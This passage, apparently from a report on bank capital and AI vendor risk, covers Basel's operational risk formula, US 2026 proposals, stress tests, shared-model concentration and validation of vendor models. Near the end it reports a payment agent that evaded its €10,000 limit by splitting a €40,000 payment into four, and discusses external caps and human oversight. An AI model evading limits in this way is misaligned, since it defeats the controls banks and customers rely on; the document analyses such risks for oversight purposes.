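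Spending on AI does not enter the formula either, because the BI excludes administrative expenses, including staff costs and fees for outsourced IT. If the example bank replaces 200 chat staff with an agent that runs on provider A, it swaps one excluded expense for another. The BI and the capital requirement stay the same, even though the chat service now stops whenever provider A has an outage.

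Fees for outsourced financial services do count. If the bank paid another company to process its payments, the cost would be included in fees paid. But the formula uses the larger of fees received and fees paid, and the example bank receives almost three times as much as it pays, so the cost would not change its capital requirement.

An AI failure can lower the requirement. Suppose an outage drives away customers and the bank's fee income falls by €300m for one year. Lost income is not an operational loss, so the loss component does not change. The three-year average of fee income falls by €100m, which reduces the BI component by €15m at the 15% rate. The ILM rises slightly to about 1.003 because the same losses are now measured against a smaller BI component. Overall, the requirement falls by about €11m.

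### Why Basel dropped banks' own models

Large banks could once use internal models to set their own operational risk capital. The 2004 Basel agreement called these the Advanced Measurement Approaches. In 2006, US regulators proposed requiring some banks to use them and letting others opt in (Federal Register, 2006). A bank using them had to estimate the annual loss it would exceed in only one year in a thousand. The estimate had to draw on the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios of what might go wrong, and an assessment of its business environment and controls.

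The last two were forward-looking. Under these rules, the example bank could have written a scenario in which provider A withdraws its models, estimated the cost, and held capital against it before anything happened. A supervisor could have challenged the scenario, and moving some services to provider C might have reduced the capital. Basel's present formula has no input for such a scenario or for the move to provider C.

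bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital* quotes the Basel Committee's 1999 concerns about how robust such models would be and how good the data were. The Committee removed the models in its 2017 revision of the rules.

The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) describes the faults in banks' models. Very large losses are rare, so the models relied on a few data points and on judgements that outsiders could not easily check. Banks with similar risks could face different requirements, and banks had a reason to prefer models that produced lower ones. Nobody can check an estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss every day, as a trading desk can check its model against market prices.

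The data problem is severe for withdrawals by AI providers. If withdrawals happen once every ten years, the once-in-a-thousand-years loss is the cost of the worst withdrawal in a hundred; if they happen once every 50 years, it is the cost of the worst in twenty. The only major case so far, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has no published cost. Any figure from the example bank's model would therefore come almost entirely from its staff's assumptions.

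Dropping the models removed forward-looking judgement from the minimum requirement, along with numbers that were probably not very reliable. Banks still use scenarios in their own planning, and supervisors still use them when setting add-ons.

### Where the multiplier is fixed at one

Basel lets a national authority set the ILM at 1 for all its banks. The EU has done this, as Risk.net's *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up* notes. Australia has too, and the UK has made the same choice for the rules it is due to apply from January 2027. Canada and Japan are among the countries where losses still affect the requirement.

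Because the example bank is in the EU, its requirement would in practice stay at €1.47bn after the €500m loss, the same as if it had lost nothing, rather than rise by €197m. Its capital ratio would stop falling at 15.7%. The only way losses can still affect the requirement is through other operating expenses, which has a small effect in general and none for this bank.

One argument for holding the ILM constant is simplicity, and another is that past losses may reveal little about future risk. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three US banking regulators, said that a 2023 US proposal that included the multiplier probably "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk". The consultancy FedFin (2023) objected that only the operational risk part of the proposal was based on past losses, while the parts on loans and trading assessed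 the risks a bank held at the time.

However, the Risk Accounting Standards Board cites Curti and Migueis (2023), two Federal Reserve economists, who found that past operational losses help to predict future ones even after allowing for many of a bank's financial characteristics. They attribute this to losses reflecting things that are hard to observe, such as weak controls. They also found that the number of losses predicts better than their size. This is a weakness in Basel's version of the multiplier, which uses the total amount lost. One €500m loss from a provider's collapse raises the ILM exactly as much as 5,000 losses of €100,000 each, although the 5,000 are probably a worse sign about how the bank is run.

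The internal loss multiplier (ILM) acts too late and too weakly to make much difference for AI vendor risk, but it is the only part of the formula that can respond to how well a bank manages its suppliers. With the ILM fixed at 1, a careful bank and a careless one of the same size permanently have the same minimum capital requirement.

### The US proposal of March 2026

In the United States, the operational risk charge normally does not affect how much capital banks must hold. The largest banks calculate two sets of capital ratios and must meet the stricter. One set uses the banks' own models, including for operational risk. The other, the US standardised approach, has no operational risk charge but is generally stricter. The capital these banks hold against operational losses comes mostly from the annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much they would lose in a severe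 recession.

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to replace both sets with one. In their staff memo to the Federal Reserve's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) argue that the internal models added complexity and burden without matching benefits. The board approved the proposal by six votes to one. The new rules would be compulsory only for the nine largest and most international banking groups, though others could opt in. Most US banks would therefore still have no operational risk formula.

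The proposal has no internal loss multiplier, unlike the agencies' 2023 version, which they have withdrawn. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), operational losses would instead go into the noninterest income part of the business indicator. That part is a three-year average, so a loss would affect the requirement for three years, not ten as under the 2023 version. A $500m loss, if counted in full, would add $167m to the business indicator and, at rates of 15% or 18%, $25m or $30m to the requirement.

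The bigger change is to fee income. Basel caps the interest part but not the services part. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large US banks, complained that the same design in the 2023 proposal penalised banks that earn fees. PwC's *Our Take* (2026) explains that the new proposal merges Basel's services and financial parts into a single noninterest component and departs from Basel in two ways. Banks would subtract noninterest expenses from noninterest income, and only 30% of income and expenses would count for investment management, investment services and treasury services other than lending.

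If €2bn of the example bank's BI came from investment management and the US discount applied, its BI would fall to €8.6bn and its requirement would fall by €210m. The bank's mix of business would therefore affect its requirement slightly more than a €500m loss involving its AI provider, which would add €197m under the full Basel formula.

The Federal Reserve (2026) justifies the discount by the lower operational risk it has observed in these activities. That is reasonable, but its observations come from a time when people did most of the work. If AI agents take over checking trades and client instructions, past losses will be a poorer guide to future ones, and a 70% discount would leave less capital to cover unexpected losses.

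If the final rule let banks subtract the fees they pay to AI companies as expenses, a bank that spent more on AI could, oddly, have a lower operational risk requirement. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other business groups asked the agencies to specify the inputs to this part of the formula.

As of 6 December 2026, the agencies had not adopted a final rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on about 1 December that one was close, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reports that the board has scheduled its vote for 10 December. The final text may differ from the proposal on any of these points.

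### The banks' case that the charge is too high

Whether the US proposal raises or lowers operational risk capital depends on the comparison. The agencies' tables, which Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces, give these figures for the nine groups:

| | Banks' own models | Requirement that binds today | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational risk-weighted assets | $1,745bn | – | $927bn |
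| Highest-quality capital required for operational risk, including stress tests | $180bn | $113bn | $130bn |

Capital for operational risk would rise by 14.9% compared with the requirement that determines what banks must hold, even after a planned cut in the stress test's operational losses. Aiken and colleagues expected that operational risk requirements "would not change meaningfully", but 14.9% is a meaningful increase. Operational risk-weighted assets would fall by almost half compared with the banks' own models, but those models seldom set the requirement. Total requirements for the nine groups would still fall by 4.8%, because other parts of the package are looser.

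The Bank Policy Institute argues that large banks would have to cover the same losses twice, through the new formula and through the stress test. It calculates that the two would total 20.9% of annual revenue for eight of the nine groups, with 15.9% from the formula and 5.0% from the stress test. Their worst year for operational losses was 2008, at 15.5% of revenue. The Institute says even that figure is too high because the data assign the legal costs of the financial crisis to 2008, although banks paid them over several years.

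Its remedy is a single 12% rate for every bank, which would cut operational risk-weighted assets by $272bn. The example bank's requirement would fall from €1.47bn to €1.2bn.

The comparison with 2008 is weaker than it looks because it pools eight banks that all survived the crisis, and a single bank's worst year can be far worse than the group's average. A bank also cannot use up the capital that meets its minimum requirement in a bad year, because falling below the minimum already puts it in serious trouble with its supervisor. One would expect a requirement somewhat above the worst loss on record.

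On AI vendors, though, the banks have a point about the amount. The example bank's €1.47bn is about 200 times the estimated cost of a well-handled withdrawal by provider A and about three times the extreme €500m loss. The money must also cover every other operational risk, but nothing in the evidence so far suggests that provider failures alone would exhaust it. It is not clear that raising the rates would help with those failures. FedFin goes further and argues that capital could be a perverse way to deal with operational risk, given the importance and cost of insurance and internal controls.

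### The critics' case that it measures little

The Risk Accounting Standards Board, a small British body that promotes methods for measuring operational risk, supports the end of internal models but says that the BI measures only scale. It gives the example of two payment platforms with the same income, one running on ageing systems with serious unresolved audit findings and the other modern and recently tested. The formula treats them alike. The Board says the BI also misses dependence on outside suppliers, which does not show up in income or assets.

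The Board wants US regulators to run a pilot in which banks report a small set of standard indicators, such as control test results, overdue repairs, and concentration in particular suppliers or technologies. Regulators would then check whether these indicators predict losses better than size and loss history do. The indicators would not affect banks' capital requirements, at least at first. The proposal is modest and the Board has an interest in the answer, but the pilot addresses the right gap and would produce evidence that does not exist today.

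Adding supplier concentration directly to the formula would be harder. The example bank's Herfindahl index ranges from 0.10 to 0.82, depending on whether it counts direct suppliers, model providers or clouds. A rule would have to pick one of these layers, and a bank could then improve its score there while staying just as exposed on the others. Regulators would also have to decide how much capital to require for a given level of concentration. The Basel Committee could draw on years of bank losses to set its 12%, 15% and 18% rates, but no comparable record shows how much more a bank with an index of 0.46 loses than one with 0.34. Regulators would have to guess, much as banks did when they ran their own models.

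## Adding capital through scenarios, supervisory judgement and stress tests

Basel's operational risk formula has no input for a loss that has not happened yet, so banks and supervisors use judgement to account for such losses. A bank imagines a severe event, estimates the loss and compares it with its capital. Its supervisor can then ask it to hold more capital. In the United States, the Federal Reserve estimates severe losses itself in a yearly stress test.

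### From a feared event to a number

A useful scenario names a provider, a duration and the services that stop. The example bank's map points to provider A. Suppose it is unavailable for ten working days. Even the easiest services take two weeks to move to another model, so none of them would be running again before provider A came back. The bank's staff estimate the costs as follows (all figures are illustrative):

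| Cost | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | €60m | Emergency staff and contractors, including months spent clearing the backlog |
| Compensation | €90m | 900,000 customers receive €100 each |
| Fraud | €150m | Weaker checks let through an extra €15m a day |
| Fines | €200m | Regulators find that the bank had no workable backup |
| Total | €500m | |

Someone who did not write the scenario should then challenge its figures. The temporary staff in the bank's estimate of a permanent withdrawal would cost only €1.4m for two weeks, so the €60m depends almost entirely on the backlog. The fines are more than three times what TSB paid after a disruption that lasted eight months. A reviewer who accepted only costs with a precedent would end up nearer €70m, the cost of a failure on TSB's scale. The staff who wrote the scenario could reply that a severe scenario is supposed to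 be worse than the cases on record, and that TSB is only one case. Both positions are reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of seven.

Frequency is even harder to estimate. If the outage happens once in 50 years, it costs €10m a year on average. The only evidence for that frequency is the short list of suspensions and outages so far.

The €500m is only 34% of the bank's €1.47bn operational risk requirement, but that requirement also has to cover rogue traders, lawsuits and floods. The bank therefore needs to know how much it could lose in a year across all its scenarios combined.

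Suppose the bank has ten severe scenarios, each costing €500m and happening once in 50 years, and measures a bad year by Basel's old one-in-a-thousand standard for internal models. If the ten events are independent, three or more fall in the same year about once in 1,160 years, so the standard requires the bank to hold enough capital for two, or €1.0bn. Now suppose three of the ten (the outage, a leak of customer data and a run of wrong payments) always happen together, when intruders compromise provider A. Each event is as costly and as frequent as before, but the bank now needs €2.0bn.

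| | All ten events independent | Three of them happen together through provider A |
|---|---|---|
| Each event once in 50 years | €1.0bn | €2.0bn |
| Each event once in 100 years | €1.0bn | €1.5bn |

With a shared provider, a €1.47bn requirement leaves the bank €530m short if the events come once in 50 years and €30m short if they come once in 100. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those two frequencies. The calculation is still useful because it shows that shared causes can matter more than the cost of any single event, which a bank will miss if it lists its scenarios separately.

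### What supervisors do with the estimate

In the UK and the EU, a bank writes up its scenarios in a regular assessment of its own capital needs, which its supervisor reviews. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority can then set a supervisory add-on that the bank must meet at all times. The European Central Bank also sets a binding add-on, and gives each bank separate, non-binding guidance based on its stress test results. Under EU law, the add-on for a risk is, broadly, the gap between the capital the supervisor considers adequate for it and the Pillar 1 minimum. For the example bank, the outage alone would justify no add-on, because €500m is well below the €1.47bn minimum. The combined €2.0bn would justify €530m, or about 0.35% of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

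Unlike the Internal Loss Multiplier, an add-on can take effect before a loss occurs, and the supervisor can remove it once the bank has a tested backup. However, the bank makes the first estimate and has a reason to keep it low, and two supervisors could reach different figures from the same map.

US practice is more mechanical. The Federal Reserve sets a large bank's stress capital buffer based on the fall in the bank's capital ratio that it projects in its stress test, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer faces limits on payouts to shareholders. In their June letter on the US capital proposal, the Bank Policy Institute, the Financial Services Forum and other business groups contrasted this with other jurisdictions, where stress test results only inform Pillar 2.

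Some supervisory exercises test recovery instead of capital. In 2024 the European Central Bank had 109 banks work through a scenario in which a cyber-attack got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. It assessed how they would respond and recover, and kept the results out of its capital guidance. The same format would suit a two-week loss of provider A. Banks would have to show which services they could restart and in what order, and supervisors could compare the answers without agreeing on how often such a loss would occur.

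A reverse stress test starts from a chosen level of damage and works back to what could cause it. The European Central Bank chose this format for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk. To take three percentage points off the example bank's capital ratio, an AI failure would have to cause a loss of €4.5bn, nine times the loss from the outage. If the bank's staff could not construct such a failure, they would learn that provider A threatens the bank's services much more than its solvency.

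### Operational losses in the US stress test

The Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* (2025) describes how the US test turns past losses into future ones. The Fed pools the loss records of all the banks it tests, which lost nearly $450bn to operational events between 2000 and 2023. It handles each of Basel's seven event types separately and proceeds in this order:

1. It divides each loss by the bank's assets and sets aside the largest 1% as "tail" losses.
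2. It estimates how many tail losses a given bank should expect over nine quarters, averaging the bank's own record with a share of the industry's.
3. It simulates those nine quarters 250,000 times. Each run draws a number of tail losses, picks that many at random from the industry pool, and scales them to the bank's size.
4. It takes the 93rd percentile of the simulated totals and adds the bank's average smaller losses.

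The Fed chose the 93rd percentile because it counted four severe recessions between 1956 and 2015, or one every 15 years. It ignores money that banks recover after a loss, on the grounds that recoveries shrink in bad times.

This method's clear strength for AI vendor risk is that every bank's projection can reflect a failure that only one bank has suffered, whereas Basel's multiplier counts only a bank's own losses. If one US bank with $300bn of assets lost $500m when a provider failed, and the loss ranked in the top 1%, it would enter the pool used for every bank. A bank ten times larger that drew it in the simulation would face a $5bn loss.

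Until that happens, the pool contains little that resembles a provider failure. Business disruption and system failures made up 1.3% of the losses that banks reported for 2000 to 2022. Clients, products and business practices made up 72.5%, much of it legal costs from the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of an event that can hit many banks at once, but a loss drawn from the pool cannot be larger, relative to assets, than the worst loss already in it.

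Rare events can also drop out of the projection altogether. If a bank expects a tail loss of a certain type less than about once in 31 years, more than 93% of the simulated runs contain none, so the 93rd percentile for that type is zero. A provider failure expected once in 50 years would add nothing if it were modelled on its own. In practice it would share an event type with other system failures, which raises the combined frequency, but the test still captures little about individual rare events.

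The model is also not designed to distinguish between banks with different suppliers. The Fed describes it as "not meant to capture exposures to specific operational loss events" of individual banks, and encourages banks to account for those exposures in their own projections. As with Basel's formula, a bank's figure would be the same whether it relied on one AI provider or five.

Adding an AI outage to the Fed's scenario would not help either. In 2025 the Fed proposed dropping a second model that tied operational losses to unemployment, house prices and other economic variables, because its results were unstable. The remaining simulation does not use the scenario. Retail Banker International reported that the 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed a deep global recession with stress in property and corporate debt. Adding two weeks without a major AI provider would not have changed the operational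 losses projected by this simulation.

### The September 2026 reforms

The Fed completed a wider overhaul of its stress test on 30 September 2026. It must now invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, according to *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two market shocks each year, and the worse one will count. From 2028, a bank's buffer will be based on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects these changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. The rule and the Fed's choice of models for the 2027 test took effect on 2 November.

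The vote was six to one. Michael Barr, the dissenting governor, had objected to the proposal in a statement a year earlier (Federal Reserve, 2025). He argued that the new limits on scenarios would make the tests easier to game and less able to "probe salient or unusual risks", and that banks would manage to the Fed's models instead of investing in their own risk management. The loss of a shared AI provider is one such unusual risk. Averaging results over two years matters less than the limits on scenarios. If a new scenario added 0.4 points to a bank's projected fall in capital in one year only, the buffer would rise by 0.2 points for two years, so the total effect would be the same but spread over a longer period.

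Banks had sued for more openness, and their associations welcomed the result, saying that public comment would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan. This argument is fair for recessions, for which the Fed has decades of data that outsiders can check. It is weaker for an AI outage, where a test is useful partly because it shows whether a bank can cope with something it did not rehearse.

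Barr and another critic would rather separate the tests' two jobs, setting capital and finding weaknesses. In September 2025 Barr proposed setting capital separately from stress test results and tailoring it more closely to each bank, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Fed to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and push for fixes, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Such a test could include an AI provider's failure right away, since nobody would have to agree on exactly how much capital it required.

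The stress test has little practical effect on banks' capital requirements for now. In the June 2026 results, banks' combined capital fell by the smallest amount since 2020, and the Fed left every buffer unchanged (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

### Twenty banks at once

Suppose twenty banks identical to the example bank all rely on provider A. The ten-day outage costs each of them €500m, or €10bn in total, in the same two weeks. Each bank's capital ratio falls to 15.7%, as it did for the example bank alone, so capital set bank by bank still protects depositors at all twenty.

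The twenty estimates are probably too low, though, because each bank assumed that only it would be affected. In a shared outage, all twenty would look for temporary staff and a second model in the same week. If each bank then restored its capital ratio by reducing risk-weighted assets instead of raising capital, it would cut about €3.1bn, or €62bn across all twenty, and some of that would be lending to households and companies.

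The deeper difficulty is that each bank's requirement would be the same if the twenty banks used twenty unconnected providers. Suppose each provider fails once in 50 years. The table gives the average loss per bank in the worst 1% of years, a measure called expected shortfall:

| Number of banks | Each on a separate provider | All on provider A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500m | €500m |
| 20 | €69m | €500m |
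| 1,000 | €16m | €500m |

When the twenty banks use separate providers, their failures are spread over the years, so the system has few very bad years. Adding more banks gives no protection if they all share a provider. A supervisor who examined only one of the banks would not see the difference between the two cases.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) generalize this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own and the paper is preliminary. They prove that when a "fleet" of AI agents runs on one foundation model, the shared model puts a floor under the fleet's expected shortfall that remains however large the fleet grows.

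Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use to calculate expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. They replace these with the probability that an AI agent takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches. A bank can reduce the blast radius by itself, for example with a payment limit. But if every bank's agents share a model, harmful actions can happen at all of them at once.

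Several of the paper's results concern irreversible harm. The paper takes as an axiom that a review cannot catch an irreversible action before it takes effect. It follows that only prevention can hold the worst losses below a set limit, and no amount of monitoring or later correction can. The paper also finds that the chance of an irreversible disaster eventually happening is the same under every policy of watching and intervening while the agents run. Separating agents from one another can stop a fault from spreading between them, but it does not lower the minimum risk that comes from the model they share.

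The chapter on attackers adds that a model many banks use is an attractive target, because the attacker's potential gain grows with the number of banks while the cost of the attack may not. Each bank invests too little in prevention because some of the benefit goes to the others, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. This is a standard economic reason for regulation, but capital requirements based on each bank alone do not address it.

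The paper recommends limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur, which is closer to a concentration cap than to a capital requirement. One section is titled "Why there is no analogue of capital", and the paper's version of the usual risk management process replaces a bank's capital calculation with a decision about how tightly to contain an agent.

How far the theorems can be relied on depends on their assumptions. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibrating them to real data the central open problem. The axiom about irreversible actions also depends partly on system design, since a bank can make an agent's large payments reversible by holding them for an hour before sending them. The paper would count this delay as prevention, so the theorem remains true, but it shows less about what monitoring can do than it first appears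 to. The result on shared models is more robust because it needs little more than the arithmetic in the table above.

### A simulated compromise of an AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) tries to estimate what happens when a shared supplier fails and banks also owe each other money. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime software to banks. The simulation has 60 invented AI vendors and 220 invented banks, with about 2,500 vendor-bank links and 1,400 loans and other exposures between banks. The average bank uses 11 vendors, and the most widely used vendor serves 194 banks.

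Each simulation begins with one compromised vendor. Each day, an infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and an 18% chance of recovering. Banks that use infected vendors can become impaired, and are more likely to if they depend heavily on AI. Once a bank is impaired enough, it passes losses to the banks that have lent to it, and a bank defaults when these losses use up nearly all its capital.

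| Where the compromise starts | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical vendors | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612bn |
| A vendor of middling importance | 71 | 1.4 | $194bn |
| A minor vendor | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The average loss rose to $3,021bn when two of the top vendors failed together, and to $2,342bn when one top vendor took twice as long to fix the fault. Compromising ten minor vendors at once caused almost no loss. Leytes concludes that concentration matters more than the number of vendors that fail.

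The ranking is plausible, but the dollar amounts are unrealistic. The $1.6 trillion is about 1,400 times Parametrix's estimate of what CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the largest US banks. Much of the gap arises because, in the model, any two vendors with a common customer can infect each other, and an average vendor shares a bank with 41 of the other 59. At the peak of an average run that starts with a top vendor, 43 of the 60 vendors are infected. The scenario is therefore closer to the collapse of most of the AI industry than to the failure of one company. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks spread through shared code and login systems and not merely through shared customers.

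Leytes also trained a model to predict which vendors would cause the largest cascades. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly better than a standard method at 0.81. But the data came from formulas that Leytes wrote, so the model was largely learning to recover those formulas. Leytes says that this biases the results upwards, that the data don't match any particular country or vendor, and that none of the figures is a forecast for a real institution. Supervisors could replace the invented links with real ones from the registers that EU banks keep under DORA, but they would still have to guess the losses that follow when a bank's AI fails.

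The paper proposes using the prediction to set capital. If a vendor scored in the top tenth for risk and served enough banks, every bank whose reliance on it exceeded a certain share of the bank's Tier 1 capital would need an extra buffer, scaled to the bank's operational risk requirement. Leytes compares this with the surcharges for concentrated lending.

The comparison fails because loans and reliance on a vendor are measured differently. A bank can divide a loan's amount in euros by its capital, but the simulation measures reliance on a vendor as a share of the bank's AI work, and Leytes does not explain how to convert that share into euros. The measure in the large exposures framework would produce no buffer for the example bank. If the top vendor serves 194 of 220 banks, as in the simulation, up to 88% of banks could have to hold the buffer, so it would do little to distinguish careful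 banks from careless ones.

### Should reliance on one provider cost capital?

The best argument for a surcharge is that banks buy too little protection when they consider only their own losses. Suppose a tested backup for the example bank's six services on provider A costs €20m a year and prevents the whole €500m loss. With one outage in 50 years, the backup saves the bank an average of €10m a year, so a bank that looks only at averages will not buy it. If each euro of capital costs the bank seven cents a year, as before, a surcharge of about €143m, a tenth of its operational risk requirement, would cost it €10m a year. If the surcharge were removed once the backup worked, the backup would be worth buying.

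The right surcharge is hard to set because it depends on how often the outage occurs, which nobody knows, as well as on the price of a backup and how much harm falls on customers and other banks. By the same arithmetic, if the outage comes once in 100 years, the backup saves only €5m a year and the surcharge has to be €214m. A supervisor would also have to choose a measure on which to base the surcharge. The Herfindahl index is a poor choice because it ignores idle backups, which the surcharge should encourage.

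Opponents can also argue that banks already hold enough capital. The US business groups calculate that the new formula and the stress test together already cover more than the industry's worst year of operational losses. By contrast, Barr opposed all three capital proposals in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) because, combined with the stress test changes, they would lower banks' common equity. Neither position settles whether banks hold the right amount of capital for AI provider failures, because the existing requirements are based on past losses that include few provider failures. But the outage alone would not come close to using up the example bank's requirement.

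A surcharge on the leading provider could move every bank to the second-largest. Even if banks did diversify, the financial system might benefit less than the individual banks. If ten banks rely wholly on provider A and ten wholly on provider B, a failure at A costs ten banks €500m each. If all twenty split their work evenly between A and B, it costs twenty banks €250m each. Each bank is safer, but the total loss is still €5bn, and the failure affects customers of all twenty banks. A shortage of alternatives is probably a stronger objection to surcharges on cloud providers than on model providers, but a bank that switches models may still depend on the same cloud.

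These objections apply most strongly to a surcharge set by formula. A supervisor could avoid several of them by tying a temporary add-on to a test. The example bank's supervisor could ask it to switch off provider A on a quiet Sunday and time how long chat takes to return on another model. The supervisor could keep a €143m add-on in place until that time is within the bank's one-day impact tolerance. The amount would still be partly arbitrary, but the bank would know what it had to do to have the add-on removed.

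## Validating a model the bank did not build

Switching off provider A on a quiet Sunday would show how fast the example bank can restore its chat service, but not whether the service's answers are right in normal use. Supervisors deal with wrong answers through rules on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. These rules set out how banks should test, document and limit their models, but they add no separate capital requirement. EU law lists model risk as part of operational risk, so the example bank's €1.47bn requirement already has to cover it. That requirement does not depend on whether or how often the bank tests its models.

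### How banks check a model of their own

Suppose a bank's own staff build a model that estimates how likely a mortgage applicant is to default. Before the bank uses it, other employees or outside experts validate it. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with the other two federal bank regulators, validation has three parts:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** Validators ask whether the design makes sense, what the developers assumed and which data they chose. If the data contained almost no self-employed borrowers, this is where someone should notice.
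2. **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 450 defaulted, the bank adjusts or rebuilds it.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff keep checking after launch, because customers, products and markets change.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means that the people checking a model need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using the model earlier if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

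### Where the method breaks down

The example bank struggles at the first step of validating provider A's model because it cannot see the training data or the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. The Federal Reserve and other regulators accept that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but they still count understanding a vendor model's design and development data as sound practice. A bank that buys a credit score from a specialist can partly meet that standard using the vendor's documents. The makers of foundation models, however, train them on enormous amounts of text and tell customers little about what it includes. If the bank ran an open-weight model, it would have the weights, but its validators still could not tell from them why the model answers that a repayment charge does not apply.

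The regulators suggest that when the theory behind a model is hard to assess, a bank may find it more practical to compare the model with others. This comparison is a weaker check for foundation models, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

The same question can also get different answers. A credit scoring model normally gives one applicant the same score every time, whereas a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose the example bank's chat assistant misstates the repayment charge in 5% of replies to a particular question. A tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the mistake, and would need to ask 45 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

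Provider A's model also has no fixed purpose, and validators judge a model against its purpose. The mortgage model has only one, while Provider A's model answers customers, reads payslips and repairs payments, and an employee may find a new use for it next week. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose systems. The bank needs a validation report for each use, because a single report on the whole model would be of little value.

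Outcomes analysis requires a known outcome to compare with the model's output. In the ordinary course of business, a bank learns whether a borrower defaulted at no extra cost, but it doesn't learn whether a summary of a phone call left out the customer's main complaint. Someone has to read the transcript and judge, which costs money, and two readers may disagree.

Finally, if provider A updates its model overnight, as in the case of the misread incomes, the bank's validation report describes a model the bank no longer uses.

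### What a bank can still test

A bank can still test the model on its own work. Suppose the example bank's chat assistant receives 100,000 questions about mortgages a month (figures are illustrative). Staff draw 1,000 at random, write down the right answers without seeing the assistant's, and compare the two. The assistant gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%.

With a sample of 1,000, the true rate probably lies between about 1.3% and 3.1%, or between 1,300 and 3,100 wrong answers a month. The average also doesn't show what the errors are about. If 18 concern branch opening hours and two concern repayment charges, the bank has learned mostly about harmless mistakes and almost nothing about expensive ones, so it would do better to draw extra questions on charges and arrears.

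The bank can then ask for a fixed version of the model. Providers commonly offer business customers a dated version that stays the same until they retire it. A bank that deals directly with the provider can specify one itself. If the model comes inside a vendor's product, the vendor chooses the version, and whether the bank gets notice of changes depends on its contract.

When a new version does arrive, the bank should put the same 1,000 questions to it. Suppose the new version gets 30 wrong instead of 20:

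| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 968 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 18 |

If the bank tested each version on a different set of 1,000 questions, a rise from 20 errors to 30 would be weak evidence that the model had become worse, because equally good versions would differ by that much about 15% of the time. The bank would need about 3,800 questions for each version to detect that increase in the error rate reliably. If both versions answer the same questions, the bank can compare them on only the 14 where one was right and the other wrong. The new version got 12 of these wrong and two right, a split that would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Some of the 14 differences may come from randomness in the answers, so the bank should ask each question several times before it attributes the extra errors to the update.

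Running the same questions every night would also help the bank catch unannounced updates. The bank still has to sample real conversations, because customers start asking about things the original 1,000 questions did not cover. Using a second AI model to mark the answers makes both checks cheaper, but that model may share the assistant's mistakes.

Testing is much less useful for catching rare and costly errors. Suppose a bank tests its agent for repairing failed payments on 300 payments and finds no mistakes. An agent that misdirects 1% of payments would pass that test about one time in 20, and it would misdirect about 50 payments a day if it handled 5,000. To be similarly confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without an error.

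### Limits and human approval

For an agent like this, limits protect the bank more than tests do. The payment agent described earlier got round its €10,000 limit by splitting a €40,000 payment into four. A €10,000 daily cap on total payments to any one account, enforced by the payment system, would have blocked three of the four parts. The cap has to be enforced outside the agent, because the agent could fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

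Human approval is the other safeguard. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains two terms that US examiners now use. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an action before it happens. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If a payment cannot be recalled, a person who is only watching may step in too late.

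If an employee spends a minute approving each of the 5,000 payments, the bank needs about 11 people a day. If it requires approval only for the largest tenth, it needs about one. People who approve hundreds of correct payments a day also tend to stop checking them, so the bank could occasionally insert a few wrong ones and count how many its staff catch.

### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

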